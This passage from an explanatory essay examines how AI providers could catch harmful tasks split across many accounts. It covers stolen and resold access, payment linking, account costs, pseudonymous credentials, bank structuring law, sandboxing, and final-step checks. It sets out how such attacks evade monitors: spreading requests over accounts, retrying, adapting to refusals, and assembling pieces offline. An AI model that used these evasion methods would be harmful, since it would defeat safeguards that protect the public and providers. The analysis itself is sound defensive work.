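When access is resold, one account may carry requests from many strangers, so a monitor could mistake their unrelated questions for parts of one task. One customer's requests may also go out through many accounts, so a monitor could miss that they belong together. Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once (The Hacker News, 2026). If such a network assigned requests to accounts at random, the chance that at least two of a customer's three requests went through the same account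 would be about 0.015%.

Thieves also take over the accounts of real customers. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports on a study in which the identity company Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data contained thousands of session tokens that still worked. A session token is a code that keeps a user logged in, so whoever steals one can use the account without logging in. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, so the count includes more than stolen AI access. A physical key protects the login, but by itself it does not protect a session stolen afterwards.

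When AI accounts are stolen, the real account holders suffer most. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that these thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills. In the worst cases summarised in *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day and total losses reached up to $1 million. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys also power a hacking tool sold on criminal forums. A provider that bans the account used in an attack may therefore cut off a company whose key was stolen.

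A provider could ask for the physical key again before each sensitive request, which would stop a thief who has only a session token. This check would be impractical for software that runs unattended overnight, and a reseller who holds the key could still approve its customers' requests.

### Payment records and the price of a new account

Payment records can reveal that accounts with different names have the same payer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that payment patterns and matching internet addresses helped confirm who was responsible.

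Payment details do not always identify the user. They lead to the reseller when customers buy through one, and to the victim when a thief uses a stolen key. A large company may also pay for thousands of employees with one card, and treating them all as one principal would produce many false alarms. Requiring a card also excludes people who don't have one.

Another approach is to make each new account cost something, such as a fee, a waiting period or the effort of verification. An honest user pays once, while an attacker who spreads a task over many accounts pays each time. Suppose a task has n pieces, a new account costs c, and the provider blocks each request for a piece with probability b. If the attacker opens a new account for every attempt, then:

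expected cost of the attack = n × c / (1 − b)

If an attacker needs six pieces, each account costs $10 and the chance of being blocked is 80%, the attacker needs 30 accounts on average and spends $300. That might deter a prankster but not a government. At $1,000 per account, the total would be $30,000, but few ordinary users would pay $1,000 to open an account. The 80% block rate would also apply to legitimate newcomers who need one of those pieces.

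Charging for each attempt matters because retries are effective. With recognised accounts, Sun and colleagues' ideal monitor can stop every single attempt, but if it may block at most 1% of legitimate requests, 37% of attacks succeed with two tries per piece and 92% with sixteen. Attackers do better still when they learn from each refusal. In another experiment, an attacker that adapted its requests this way reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that used a fixed approach.

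The black market limits how much a provider can raise the price. Chavanne reports discounts of 70% to 90% on resold access, and David describes an unlimited plan for about $60 a month that Google believes runs on stolen keys. Some sellers create fake accounts in bulk to collect free trial credits. Free trials let both honest users and resellers open accounts at almost no cost, so ending them would hurt both groups.

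### Credentials without names and warnings between companies

Privacy-preserving credentials can link a person's accounts without revealing their name. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks the person once and gives them a digital credential. For each provider, the person's device calculates a pseudonym from a secret and the provider's name, and proves that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. A person always has the same pseudonym at a given provider, so that provider can combine their accounts or limit them to one. Their pseudonym is different at every other provider, so providers cannot tell that they share a customer.

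That last property protects privacy but also hides a task split across providers. If someone asks one provider for A and B and another for C, neither has a record of the full completion set. The providers could agree to use a common pseudonym for requests in one dangerous field, but this would reveal more about everyone who works in it. People can also lend or sell their credentials, just as they can their accounts.

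Companies can also warn one another directly, for example by sharing the payment details of banned accounts. VPNCentral reports that AI companies shared information after Anthropic's disclosure in February. Passing on automatic flags is risky because most of them may be false alarms, and a mistaken warning could lock an innocent person out of several services at once.

Credentials and warnings don't cover models that people run on their own computers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models. An attacker who runs one this way sends no requests to any provider and may have no reason to split the task.

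### How US banks add up cash

US banks have faced a similar problem for decades. 31 U.S.C. 5313 lets the Treasury require reports of large cash transactions, and Treasury regulations have long set the threshold at more than $10,000. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and together they exceed the threshold in one business day. The bank must identify both the person making the transaction and the person whose money it is, so the rule covers the principal even when someone else handles the cash.

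| Cash deposits totalling $12,000 | Must a bank report them? |
|---|---|
| One deposit of $12,000 | Yes |
| $6,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows they are for the same person |
| $6,000 from a shop's owner and $6,000 from an employee, both for the shop, at one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows they are both for the shop |
| $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday at one bank | No |
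| $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No |

A single bank's daily total misses the cases in the last two rows. Section 5324 covers them by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, which is called structuring. Structuring can span several days and banks, and the money itself may be legal. Prosecutors have to prove that the person split the transactions to avoid a report.

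The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, about 57,000 a day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked up only about 5% of the reports filed over the previous decade. The other reports may still have deterred some criminals, but nobody has a good measure of how many. Part of the volume comes from inflation, because the $10,000 threshold was already in force in 1972, when that amount was worth more than $70,000 in 2023 dollars. To reduce the burden, banks can exempt some established business customers who regularly handle cash, much as a monitor can trust long-standing accounts.

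A report by itself does a customer little harm, because the transaction still goes through. Enforcing the ban on splitting transactions, known as structuring, has done much more harm. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authorities had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Many of the owners ran ordinary businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. The sample covers only cases that ended in seizure, so it does not show how often bank reports lead to harm. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures by the tax authorities to money from an illegal source or money split up to hide another crime.

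An AI provider could copy the less harmful part of this system by recording suspicious combinations for review while still answering the requests. This would be harder than adding up dollars, as a bank does, because the pieces of an AI task have no common unit. A ban on splitting requests would also need proof of purpose, because people routinely divide large jobs into small questions.

### Limiting what people can do with the answers

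The second kind of remedy starts with limiting each user's access to a stated purpose. A provider could help a company approved to test websites with that work but not with missile guidance, even if it knows nothing about the company's other accounts. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign falsely claimed to work for security firms, which would be harder if the provider checked such claims. But a security tester's approved purpose may cover every piece of an attack program, so the limit does little against a dishonest tester. Honest users also have to apply again whenever their work changes.

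Sandboxed execution can also withhold the pieces from the user. For example, a hospital could prove that it owns a network and let the provider test it. The hospital would receive a list of weaknesses but not the program that found them, so no user could combine that program with anything else. This does not help customers who need the code itself, or whose networks are cut off from the internet. A sandbox can also block ordinary tasks, as Jing's did.

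A provider can also delay its answers so that it sees later requests before releasing earlier pieces. In results from Sun and colleagues, a monitor with an exact list blocked 22.35% of the legitimate requests for sensitive pieces when it had to decide at once, but would have needed to block only 17.12% if it had seen the whole record. This suggests that waiting avoids at most about a quarter of these refusals, and it slows down everyone who needs those pieces. Waiting helps more if new evidence arrives in the meantime, such as a reply from the customer's employer. Even checking a single answer before release means holding back the text until the check is complete, because a provider cannot recall words the user has already read.

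### A check where the parts meet

A check at the final step examines the combined result just before it takes effect. The parts are already in one place by then, so there is no need to guess which accounts belong together. In the shop, the final step is sending the email, and a check there can compare the address with the customer record inside the message, however many agents or sessions helped to write it. The check delays messages that need a person's approval but doesn't affect the earlier steps.

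Such a check works only if the defender controls the place where the parts are combined, every route to the harm passes through it, and the check can detect the harmful result. The tasks in DecompBench end in databases, code repositories and chat systems, so the organisation that runs those systems could install a check there. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the attacker assembles the program on its own computer. The attacker also combines the parts out of the defender's reach when a weaker private model does the harmful part, as in the work of Jones and colleagues. In these cases, the provider's last chance to act is when it releases the final missing piece, which looks the same as an answer to an honest customer.

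Someone else may control a later step. A cyberattack, for example, has to reach its victim's computers, where the victim can patch known flaws and watch for intruders. Johnson quotes NCSC officials as saying that good security practice can prevent nearly everything they have seen. Current AI-driven attacks are also noisy and easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These defences work whether the attacker used one account, a thousand resold ones or a model run at home, but each potential victim has to pay for them and keep them up to date.
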